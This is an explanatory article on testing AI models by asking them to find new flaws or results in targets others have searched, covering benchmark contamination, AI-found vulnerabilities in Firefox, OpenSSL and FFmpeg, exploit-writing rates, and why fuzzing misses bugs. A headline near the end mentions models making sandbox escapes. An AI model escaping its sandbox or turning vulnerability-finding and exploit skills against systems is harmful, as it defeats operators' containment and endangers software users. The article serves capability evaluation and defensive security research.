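# Testing AI for new discoveries on targets that earlier searches had combed

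## What is this kind of test, and why would it resist contamination?

Most tests of an AI model compare its answers with ones the testers already have. A smaller group of tests has no answer key. The testers choose a searched target, meaning a program, an open mathematical problem or a chemical space that others have already spent much effort on, and ask the model to find something the earlier searchers missed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run such tests on old software to look for security flaws, and the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have not solved.

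The main reason to use this kind of test is to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or answers, in any wording, in a model's training data. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet, where the usual benchmarks (question sets on which developers compare their models) are also available. A model that met a question during training may answer it correctly from memory, and the score doesn't show whether it did.

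### How much of a benchmark is already out there

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measured the overlap between 24 benchmarks and internet text. They built a searchable index of 46 terabytes of that text, cut each test question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters, and counted how many of the stretches appear in it. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its stretches did. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web pages for training language models, 27.7 percent of the questions they sampled from MMLU were dirty. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and nearly every developer has quoted a score on it. The rate was 32.6 percent for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The reading test SQuAD had the highest rate, 40.1 percent, but that figure is less alarming because the search covered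 the test's reading passages, which come from Wikipedia, and not its questions.

In 82.6 percent of the contaminated cases in that collection, the correct answer appeared along with the question, in the benchmark's own format. The question alone would have done limited harm. About one match in a hundred was a false alarm. Newer tests start clean but can become contaminated later. For example, three of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, were contaminated in a web crawl from January 2025. This can happen without cheating, because benchmark creators take questions from websites, quiz sites copy questions from benchmarks, and papers and blogs print sample questions.

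Developers know this and delete the matches before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical scan of all the training data for word sequences shared with 208 benchmarks. The scan flagged at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any part of the data. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges, however, that this method will not find paraphrased or translated items.

NVIDIA looked for such items when it cleaned the data for the later training stages of its Nemotron 3.5 models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the team shortlisted pairs of training samples and test questions that had similar wording or meaning, then had a language model judge each pair. It removed 20,671 samples, only about 0.09 percent of the data, but these matched 1,808 test questions in 22 of 30 benchmarks, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set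 of 500 competition problems. Several of those problems appeared in the training data in Chinese. Some of the Chinese versions also asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction itself. Such samples share almost no strings of words with the original problem but still teach the answer.

To test each method, the team disguised the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, including typing noise, paraphrase and translation. Matching by shared wording recovered about a quarter of the disguised questions, and matching by meaning recovered about half. The judging model recovered 87.5 percent on one benchmark and 79.1 percent on the other. Some of the misses are harmless, since a question that has lost most of its words reveals little. But the judging model checks only the pairs on the shortlist, so it can't catch any that the shortlist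 missed.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) counted such twins directly in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They could do this because they worked with Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. They treated a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In the portion of the data they searched, they found duplicates of 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Xu and colleagues had searched other collections for exact text matches and found at most 1.4 percent of MBPP contaminated. No single published cleaning method removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

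It is fair for a model to know how to solve a single MBPP exercise such as flattening a nested list, which any programming course covers, but training on some benchmark questions can also raise its score on others. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66 percent to at least 86. Its score on a related test stayed flat, but was so close to guessing that this is weak evidence. At the level of contamination they estimated for real training data, the gain on unseen puzzles was still 10 to 11 points. Training on reworded puzzles from a logic-grid benchmark brought almost no gain. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) also cites findings that overlap between training and test data affects some models more than others and need not change their ranking. Contamination therefore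 distorts scores by an amount that varies from test to test, so nobody can simply subtract it.

### Secret, recent and generated questions

Examiners can keep their questions secret. This stops the usual leaks through websites and blogs, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are sound or the marking is fair. The questions still pass through the developer's servers whenever examiners run the model there. Secrecy also protects only the wording, so if the training data covers the same problem in other words, as with the MBPP exercises, the model has in effect seen the question. And examiners cannot easily set a secret exam that goes beyond what they can answer themselves.

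Another approach is to use questions newer than the training data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recently released questions and programming problems. Tan and colleagues instead measure how well 80 models predict 7,000 samples of newly published text, from news to source code. They note that recency alone does not establish that a test set is clean. A new article can quote an old speech, and a new contest problem can be an old one with different numbers. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that rebuilding benchmarks is costly and that the new data can leak once released.

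Generating new puzzles avoids reusing old questions. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, wrote generators for 44 tasks, including Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and arithmetic on lists, and used conventional solving programs to check the answers. If a generator can produce *N* equally likely puzzles and the training data holds at most *C* of them, the chance that a new puzzle is already in the data is at most *C*/*N*. They put *N* above 10^15 and *C* below 10^12, which makes the chance less than one in a thousand. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the exact puzzle, but it may have learned the method from its training data. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, because they want to measure whether models learn general strategies. But the strategies for Sudoku are in textbooks, so a high score shows that a model can carry out a known procedure at length, on a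 problem that an ordinary program already solves.

### The argument for searched targets

In all of these tests, some person or program already has the answer, but a searched target has no answer key. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* why Anthropic moved toward such targets. Tests built on known software flaws made it hard to distinguish a new ability from memorization. In a few cases, when they gave their model catalogued Linux flaws, it referred to other people's published walkthroughs. They therefore turned to zero-days, software vulnerabilities that the maintainers do not yet know about. Since a zero-day cannot have appeared in the training data, they wrote, a model's discovery of one "must be genuine".

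Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Nobody knew the answer before the test, so the answer was not in the training data.
2. Able searchers had tried and failed to find it, so it was not easy to find.
3. A verifier, meaning a program or procedure that can decide whether a proposed find is correct without knowing the answer beforehand, confirms the find.
4. Therefore the success shows ability in the model.

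The argument does not require the model to have invented its methods. Carlini and colleagues say that their model used well-understood techniques, as most human experts do, and that the particular flaws and the ways it chained them together were new. This resembles the concession about generated puzzles, but it weakens the argument less here, because the earlier searchers could read any published methods the model learned from and still missed the flaw.

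That reply holds only if the earlier searchers applied those methods to the right part of the target, so the premise about able searchers is the most open to doubt. Carlini and colleagues argue that in heavily audited code the trivial bugs are gone, so whatever remains is hard to find "almost by definition". But it may be hard only for the methods that people used. A flaw in code that no automated tool ever reached could be easy to find for anyone who read that code, so it is important to know why years of testing missed the flaws that models now find. Similarly, a mathematics problem may be open because generations of mathematicians failed to solve it, or because only a few people ever looked at it. If a model finds little in a program such as curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the model may be weak or the program may have little left to find. Telling these apart requires an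 estimate of what the earlier search left behind.

The premise that nobody knew the answer means only that nobody is on record as having known it. An old journal, a private bug report or a colleague's unpublished notes may contain it, so someone has to look for it. An answer can also leak in a different form, as it does through reworded test items. Programmers copy code between projects, so a public fix for a bug in one project comes close to revealing the same bug in another.

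It is easy to confirm that a program crashes or that a machine-checked proof is valid. Confirmation is harder in chemistry, where a laboratory may have to make and measure a compound that a computer proposed, and in mathematics when the solution is a long argument in prose. The final step is to judge how much of the success to credit to the model. If the result is a proof of a famous conjecture, able people had clearly tried before, but one still has to ask whether the key ideas were already in the literature and how much human experts steered the work. Any find may also owe a good deal to the money spent, the tools around the model, or the person who chose where to look.

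### Not memorised, new, hard to find

Announcements of such successes often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that the model did not memorise the answer, that nobody knew it before, and that it was hard to find.

Finding something new is easy where nobody had a reason to look. Almost certainly, nobody has ever written down the product of two random forty-digit numbers, so a model can't have memorised it, but a computer can calculate it instantly. A bug in a program that somebody wrote last week and no one has reviewed is new in much the same way. A proof that took mathematicians centuries was certainly hard to find, but a model that recites it shows only that it has memorised the proof.

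A model can also find something that is already known but that it has not memorised. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, a researcher reports a flaw privately in March, and the model finds the same flaw in June with no internet access. The maintainers gain nothing from the second report, but the find is nearly as good evidence of what the model can do as a zero-day would be.

Testers value novelty because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had, although it may have memorised a very similar one. If a theorem turns out to be in an obscure paper from the 1970s, the model may have absorbed that paper or may have found the proof independently, and people outside the company usually cannot inspect the training data to find out. Even a new answer that the model did not memorise may have been easy to find, so evidence of difficulty has to come from the history of earlier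 attempts on the target.

### The parts of the test

Every test of this kind has a target, a prior search, a verifier, a novelty check and a budget. The clearest examples of these come from software.

The prior search is all the earlier human and machine effort on the target. For a program, it usually includes code review by people and fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer for a video player might alter some bytes of a valid video file, play the result, and repeat this millions of times. Many fuzzers keep the altered files that make the program execute new code, and alter those further. The share of the code that the inputs have executed is called coverage. Since a large program has many entry points, programmers also write harnesses, small programs that each feed the fuzzer's inputs into one of them.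 OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google started in 2016, continuously fuzzes important open-source projects and reports the crashes to their maintainers. Projects that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years are therefore attractive targets, and Carlini and colleagues regularly run Anthropic's models on about a thousand of them, through some 7,000 entry points.

We can learn little from the amount of fuzzing without knowing the method. If no harness reaches some part of the code, another decade of machine time will not expose the bugs there. That part is a blind spot, a place where a given search method cannot reach or recognise a find however long it runs. The finds that remain after the prior search, in blind spots or elsewhere, form the residual pool.

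Testers can verify memory errors with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program and stops it when it reads or writes memory it should not. The tool needs no list of known bugs. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all proved real. They used a further model run and human reviewers to judge separately whether real bugs mattered.

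In mathematics the nearest equivalent is Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules. The program can check new proofs, but it does not establish that the formal theorem matches the question people had in mind, so a person still has to read the statement carefully.

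Neither tool shows whether a find is new. That requires a novelty check, which establishes that a correct find was not already known. For a software flaw, this means asking the maintainers and searching bug reports, past fixes and the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, each of which has its own identifier, called a CVE. For a theorem, it means searching the literature and asking specialists.

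The budget covers the number of runs (independent attempts by a model, each with a fixed allowance), their cost, and the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, divides up the work and filters its output. Leaving out any of these can mislead readers. For example, Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

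## What have models found in software that had been fuzzed for years?

Language models made their first finds by helping fuzzers. In 2023 Google's OSS-Fuzz team began using a model to write harnesses that let the fuzzer reach code the existing harnesses missed. By late 2024 the new harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. They exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google's engineers thought the bug had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have exposed it. In all these cases the fuzzer still did the searching. Around late 2024, Google's Big Sleep project, in which a model examines source code directly, found a memory error in the database engine SQLite. In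 studies since then, the model has usually done the searching itself.

### More than 500 flaws in open-source projects

In February 2026, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old. The team gave the model a virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing the latest version of a project, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers. They built no special scaffold and gave no advice on using the tools, to see what the model could do "out of the box".

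The team looked only for memory errors, because a crash or AddressSanitizer can confirm that a flaw reported by the model is real. Logic errors are harder to confirm, because the program keeps running and someone has to decide what it should have done. When Carlini and colleagues tested a later model in April, they gave three more reasons for focusing on memory errors. Operating systems and browsers are largely written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. People have audited that code so often that the remaining flaws make a good test. The team also had long experience with memory errors.

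Many crashes are harmless, so the model reviewed the crashes it had found, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's security researchers then validated the flaws and wrote the first fixes by hand, and the company hired outside researchers when there were too many flaws to handle. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, a person checked all 500 flaws.

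So there is little reason to doubt that the flaws were real, but it is less clear how hard they were to find. Some of the projects had been fuzzed for years, using millions of hours of processor time. But the team also noted that many open-source projects depend on volunteers or small groups with no security staff, and it did not say how many of the 500 flaws came from each kind of project. It also did not publish the number of projects, the number of runs or the cost. The result shows that the model can find many such flaws, but not how often it succeeds.

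In one of the three examples the team described, the target's maintainers had in effect published a strong hint. Fuzzing and direct reading of the code had both failed to turn up a flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. The model then came across an earlier security fix in the project's history and saw that the same weakness remained elsewhere in the program. Nobody had reported that second flaw, so the find was new, but any human reviewer could have followed the same hint, and apparently none had.

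### Firefox: the maintainers judge the results

A search of a single well-guarded program is easier to interpret, especially if someone other than the searcher rates the bugs found. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search. Anthropic's models were close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, so the team built a harder set from old Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of these too. The team could not rule out that some were in its training data, so they had the model search the current version of Firefox.

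The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it, and the team then filed it with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. By the time they filed it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's engineers asked the team to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might not affect security. Over two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 source files, and the team submitted 112 reports.

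All 112 reports described real bugs, but only 22 were security vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. AddressSanitizer can automatically confirm that a memory error occurred, but Mozilla's engineers had to judge whether the error mattered. Their rating is more credible than Anthropic's own would be, since they had no stake in making the model look good.

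By June 2026, Anthropic's next family of models had helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some as much as 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in 6,000 files by March. If the two counts follow similar rules, those 22 were only a small part of what was there, though a reader in March could easily have concluded that the browser had few flaws left.

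### OpenSSL: how old and how serious?

OpenSSL's developers published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026. Researchers at the security company AISLE found all 12, having begun searching the library with an automated, AI-based analyser in August 2025. The company says that some of the flaws dated back to 1998 and that thousands of human reviewers had missed them.

The developers' own list, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, confirms the credit and shows which versions each flaw affects. It rates one flaw as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The high-severity flaw affects only version 3.0, released in 2021, and later versions. The moderate one affects only versions since 3.4, released in late 2024. Seven flaws reach back to version 1.1.1 or earlier, and all seven are low severity, usually because few programs use the faulty code or because the worst outcome is a crash.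 The library did contain very old flaws, but the serious one had survived about four years of scrutiny rather than twenty-five.

Nine of the 12 flaws are memory errors. In two of the other three, the software leaves part of a user's data unprotected without crashing or showing any other sign of trouble. A tool that watches for memory errors would miss these, and the developers had to confirm them from their knowledge of what the code should do. The list credits named researchers, one of them from outside AISLE, but doesn't describe how they worked. AISLE, which sells the analyser, says it found the flaws autonomously.

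On 7 April 2026, OpenSSL fixed seven more vulnerabilities, five of which AISLE had reported. According to Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, other teams had independently reported three of those five. Anthropic was one of these teams, and its report reached OpenSSL 63 days after AISLE's. OpenSSL rated the flaw they both reported as low severity because an attacker could use it only under narrow conditions, but the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue, scored it 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. Counts of "critical" or "high-severity" finds therefore depend heavily on who rates them, and totals from different teams aren't directly comparable.

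### The same test for each new model

Counts from separate searches don't reliably measure progress between models, because a team may search a different program, or search for longer, the second time. Anthropic therefore repeats one test on the thousand or so OSS-Fuzz projects already mentioned. The model gets one run at each of the roughly 7,000 entry points, and the testers grade the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. The lowest step is a basic crash, the next three reflect how much influence the model gains over what the program writes into its memory, and the highest is complete control over what the program does next. The projects are fully patched, so a crash comes from a bug that the maintainers have not yet fixed.

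In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues compared three models on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 reached the first step at between 150 and 175 entry points and the second step at about 100. Each reached the third step only once. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, produced 595 crashes on the first two steps, a handful on the third and fourth, and ten on the fifth. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this work.

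Mythos Preview thus crashed the software at between two and four times as many entry points as the older models, depending on whether the 100 second-step cases are included in the 150 to 175 or are additional to them. The increase in complete takeovers was sharper, from none to ten. These figures count entry points, and two entry points may lead to the same faulty code, so the number of distinct flaws could be smaller.

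Even Mythos Preview found nothing at more than 90% of the entry points. The test could not show whether those entry points had no memory error or the model had missed one in its single run. A later version therefore uses only entry points with a known input that causes a crash, about 830 of them in 228 projects. The model gets no hint about the known flaw and may find a different one. Anthropic used this version in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the testing report it publishes with a new model, in June 2026, and again in the system card for Mythos 5.1. The following table combines the two sets of results.

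| Model | Entry points with any crash | Entry points with complete control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

These percentages are far higher than April's mostly because Anthropic left out the entry points where nobody knew of a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded at about 640 of the 830 entry points (76.7 percent), close to the roughly 600 of 7,000 (about 9 percent) where it caused a crash in April.

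A model's failure to find a crash is now informative, because there was certainly one to find. However, a success is weaker evidence than before, because someone had already shown that a crash at that entry point could be found. If earlier models supplied the known inputs, the test also favours the kinds of flaws that models are good at finding.

The three newest models in the table all score about 80 percent. With 830 entry points, luck alone can easily shift a score by one or two percentage points, so the test no longer separates the best models by how well they find crashes. The flaws in the remaining fifth may take more than one run to find, or they may be of a kind that this family of models tends to overlook.

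Anthropic describes the rise from 13 complete takeovers to 17 as a step up in ability. Counts that small could differ by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between Opus 5, which had four, and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 finds crashes as often as the Mythos models but gets complete control much less often, which suggests that finding a flaw and exploiting it are partly separate skills. In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

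### What a search of one program costs

The repeated test uses one run per entry point. Carlini and colleagues instead used hundreds of runs to search two famous programs and published the cost, which few teams have done. Both searches used Mythos Preview in a simple scaffold that assigned each run a different file, so that the runs would not all find the same bug.

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each. The most serious bug they found let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It was 27 years old, the oldest the team had found in any program by April. The runs also produced several dozen lesser findings, so each finding cost hundreds of dollars on average, excluding the time people spent checking the reports and writing fixes.

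FFmpeg, a library for reading and writing video, is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz software of its kind. Several hundred model runs, costing about $10,000, found a memory error that had been exploitable in principle for 16 years. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. The team running the search did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to build an attack on it. The same search found several other vulnerabilities in the library, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by the time of the team's report.

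In both programs, the headline flaw is impressively old but only moderately severe. This is not surprising if flaws with obvious consequences tend to get noticed and fixed early. The ones that remain for years are likely to be those that rarely cause trouble in ordinary use. They can still be very hard to find, but a flaw's age alone doesn't show how much harm it could do.

### From hundreds of flaws to thousands

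Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They said thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were awaiting disclosure. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the total, so the team could describe only a few. For some of the others, the team published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report on the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed and the report is public, anyone can check the report against the fingerprint to confirm that the report existed in April.

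The claim about thousands of flaws rests partly on the model's own severity ratings. Professional reviewers contracted by Anthropic checked these ratings by hand on 198 of the reports. They matched the model's rating exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent. The team reasoned that if this held for the rest, it had over a thousand critical flaws and several thousand high-severity ones.

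That is a reasonable estimate, but the 198 reports were probably not a random sample, because the team sends its reviewers the most severe findings first. Agreement on those doesn't guarantee agreement on less severe ones. The OpenSSL case also shows that competent outsiders can rate the same flaw at opposite ends of the scale, so a project's own maintainers might disagree with a rating shared by a model and the reviewers its maker pays.

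The totals have kept growing. Alongside the April report, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which selected companies and open-source developers use its restricted models to secure important software. By October 2026 the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total indicates the scale of the effort much better than it indicates how difficult the individual flaws were, which depends on how thoroughly other people had already searched each program. A smaller result from the same month is better evidence of difficulty. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems, which are among the most thoroughly searched software.

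### Flaws that do not crash anything

Most of this evidence concerns memory errors, because a machine can confirm them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) covers the harder case of logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unstated rule that its design depends on. An "oracle" is what this report calls a verifier, and no general one exists for logic bugs because every program has its own rules. The researchers compared four ways of using language models, first on past logic bugs and then on current software, and found that the simplest methods did best.

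Models found previously undisclosed flaws in four targets listed in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026): Apple's macOS; Caliptra, an open design for a security component inside chips; eBPF, the part of Linux that runs small programs inside the core of the system; and the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors.

Such finds show that models can do more than had been demonstrated before, but the usual argument from prior search applies less well to them. A fuzzer that detects only crashes can trigger a logic bug every day for ten years without reporting it. A program that has been fuzzed for years may therefore have been searched very little for logic bugs, except by human reviewers.

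### "Hardened" systems as a danger threshold

Developers also use searched targets to decide when a model has become dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, sets two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits, which are programs that use the flaws to carry out attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and during development as well at the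 Critical level.

The framework mentions hardened systems for much the same reason that researchers test on them. Almost any model can find a flaw in a careless student project, so a threshold that counted all flaws would mean little. But the framework leaves OpenAI to judge how much hardening is enough and how many systems are "many". Years of fuzzing are only one part of hardening. Another is protection that limits the damage when a flaw remains. For example, a browser's sandbox confines a web page's code so that a successful attack can't reach the rest of the computer.

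Most of the finds in this section therefore bear on only half of the Critical definition, the half about finding flaws rather than exploiting them. After Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Ben Asher and colleagues asked it to write exploits for the bugs they had reported. In several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, it succeeded twice, and only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. The team concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

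That gap closed a month later, when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98 percent of 250 attempts on a standardised version of the test, again without the sandbox. The flaws were already known and had been patched in the newer release, so the test measures the ability to exploit a given flaw rather than to discover one. Without the sandbox, the target is also less protected than a fully hardened system.

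Anthropic's upper tier of cyber risk requires a model to conduct operations completely autonomously and to develop "novel offensive capability". The company places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier. It says the model is getting closer to the upper one, but that it has yet to see novel offensive capability. Anthropic evidently does not count finding new flaws with familiar techniques as novel in this sense. By contrast, a model could meet OpenAI's definition using familiar techniques, provided that the systems were hard enough and the exploits worked.

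## Why did years of fuzzing miss those bugs?

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview found some flaws in programs that people had fuzzed for years. How impressive that is depends on how a fuzzer searches. It repeats one procedure very fast, and that procedure almost never reaches some bugs.

### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they build on the inputs that reach new code. The manual for one of them, LLVM's *libFuzzer*, describes the procedure:

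1. A programmer writes a harness and supplies a starting collection of sample inputs. For a graphics library these might be small image files, some valid and some broken.
2. The fuzzer takes an input from the collection and changes it at random, for example by altering a few bytes or splicing in a piece of another input.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records which code executes.
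4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection, where it can serve as the basis for further changes.
5. If the program crashes, or a tool such as AddressSanitizer reports an error, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a bug. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

The manual illustrates this with a toy program that checks the first three characters of its input one at a time and crashes if they are "HI!". Three random bytes have about one chance in 17 million of matching. But an input that starts with H makes the program run a new line of code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and then only has to find the I by chance, and after that the exclamation mark. In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer reached new code four times within 1,700 inputs, and the crash followed soon after.

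This works only if the program offers such stepping stones. A PNG image file, for instance, contains checksums, numbers calculated from the other data to reveal damage. If the fuzzer changes a byte, the checksum no longer matches and the program rejects the file. The program rejects a nearly correct checksum just as it rejects a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer gets no sign that it is getting closer. LLVM suggests fuzzing a special version of the program with such checks turned off. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists two similar obstacles: "magic numbers", fixed values that identify a file type, and handshakes, in which two programs must exchange several correct messages before anything else can happen.

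### Why the yield falls off

In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Fuzzers found a bug in 36 percent of the projects in the first session and in 20 percent in the second. The share had dropped below 5 percent by the 26th session, then hovered around 2 percent and rarely fell to zero.

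Those late finds may have come from recently changed code rather than from fuzzers gradually reaching deeper into old code. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research in which 77 percent of the bugs that fuzzers found came from recent changes to the program. In their own coverage figures, the median across all projects rises steadily with the number of sessions, but within individual projects the correlation ranges from strongly negative to strongly positive, with a median near zero. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, the fuzzers executed nearly the same number of lines across more than 2,000 coverage reports, even as the program kept growing.

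Adding machines to a fuzzing search brings diminishing returns in new bugs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They found that the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grows exponentially. A tester might need twice as many machines to find one more bug, four times as many to find two more, and so on. Twice as many machines will, however, find the same bugs again in half the time.

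In a simple model, each random input has a chance *p* of triggering a certain bug. After *n* inputs, the chance that the fuzzer has found the bug is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays close to zero until *n* approaches 1/*p* and then climbs quickly toward one. A fuzzer will probably find a one-in-a-million bug within a few million inputs, but a one-in-a-billion bug takes a thousand times as many. If a program contains a series of bugs, each half as likely to be triggered as the one before, doubling the number of inputs exposes about one more.

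Böhme and Falk apply this model only to fuzzers that ignore coverage, because a coverage-guided fuzzer's chances change as its collection grows. For coverage-guided fuzzers, they rely on the experiments. They simulated extra machines by speeding up recorded runs, which assumes that any number of machines can share discoveries instantly, so the same gains would take more real machines. The pattern also has exceptions in both directions. In 45 minutes, 64 simulated machines covered no more of Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, than eight did. With libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage suddenly picked up as the number of simulated machines grew. A fuzzer may therefore have more to find even after its coverage curve flattens.

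### Thirty-three times the computing power, the same eight flaws

In a controlled experiment on Java programs, 33 times the computing power brought no additional bugs. If every doubling brought another bug, it should have brought about five. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automatic bug-finding, briefly describes the experiment in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

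The team assembled 54 flaws in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen were publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 20 came from the competition, and the team planted the other 15, modelling them on real ones. Every flaw had a harness through which a suitable input could trigger it. In each case, the program performs a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command, on data that an attacker could control. These flaws differ from the memory errors that Anthropic looked for, because Java manages memory by itself. The team counted a flaw as reached if an input led the program to the sensitive operation, and as triggered if the input also set off a detector for misuse of that operation.

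Gondar's developers first ran Jazzer, the leading fuzzer for Java, on two budgets. Then they ran Gondar, which combines Jazzer with a language model.

| Search | Computing per harness | Flaws reached | Flaws triggered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer | 3 cores for 12 hours | 26 | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer | 50 cores for 24 hours | 29 | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 cores for 12 hours, plus the model | 46 | 41 | $3,051 |

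The larger Jazzer run used more than seven years of processor time. It never reached 25 of the flaws (46 percent), and it reached another 21 (39 percent) without triggering them. Of those 21, 18 required an input meeting complicated conditions, such as a file in a strict format. Coverage came within 5 percent of its final level after 15 minutes on half of the targets, and within six hours on 70 percent. Team Atlanta calls the problem "a semantic gap, not a resource gap". Random changes hardly ever produce the inputs these flaws require, but someone who understands what the code expects can write them directly.

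Even when the team gave a modified version of Jazzer the exact locations of the flaws and steered it toward them, it triggered only 12. Searching the wrong parts of the programs therefore doesn't fully explain why Jazzer missed the flaws.

In Gondar, the model reads the code that leads to each sensitive operation and writes inputs to reach it. Once an input reaches the operation, the model tries to modify it to trigger the flaw. The fuzzer runs alongside and also modifies the model's inputs, including the failed ones. In a version using GPT-5, seven of the flaws were found only because the two worked together. The model got the structure of an input nearly right, and the fuzzer's rapid changes supplied the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a much simpler scaffold with no fuzzer, triggered only 16 flaws even though the team told it where each one was.

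The team knew about every flaw in advance, so the experiment compares search methods and is not evidence that the system can find new flaws. Outside the experiment, Gondar and an earlier version of it have found four zero-days in real projects. Contamination probably explains little of the gap. By the team's count, 32 of the 54 flaws carried no risk of contamination, and the models' logs contained no identifiers or distinctive strings from published attacks.

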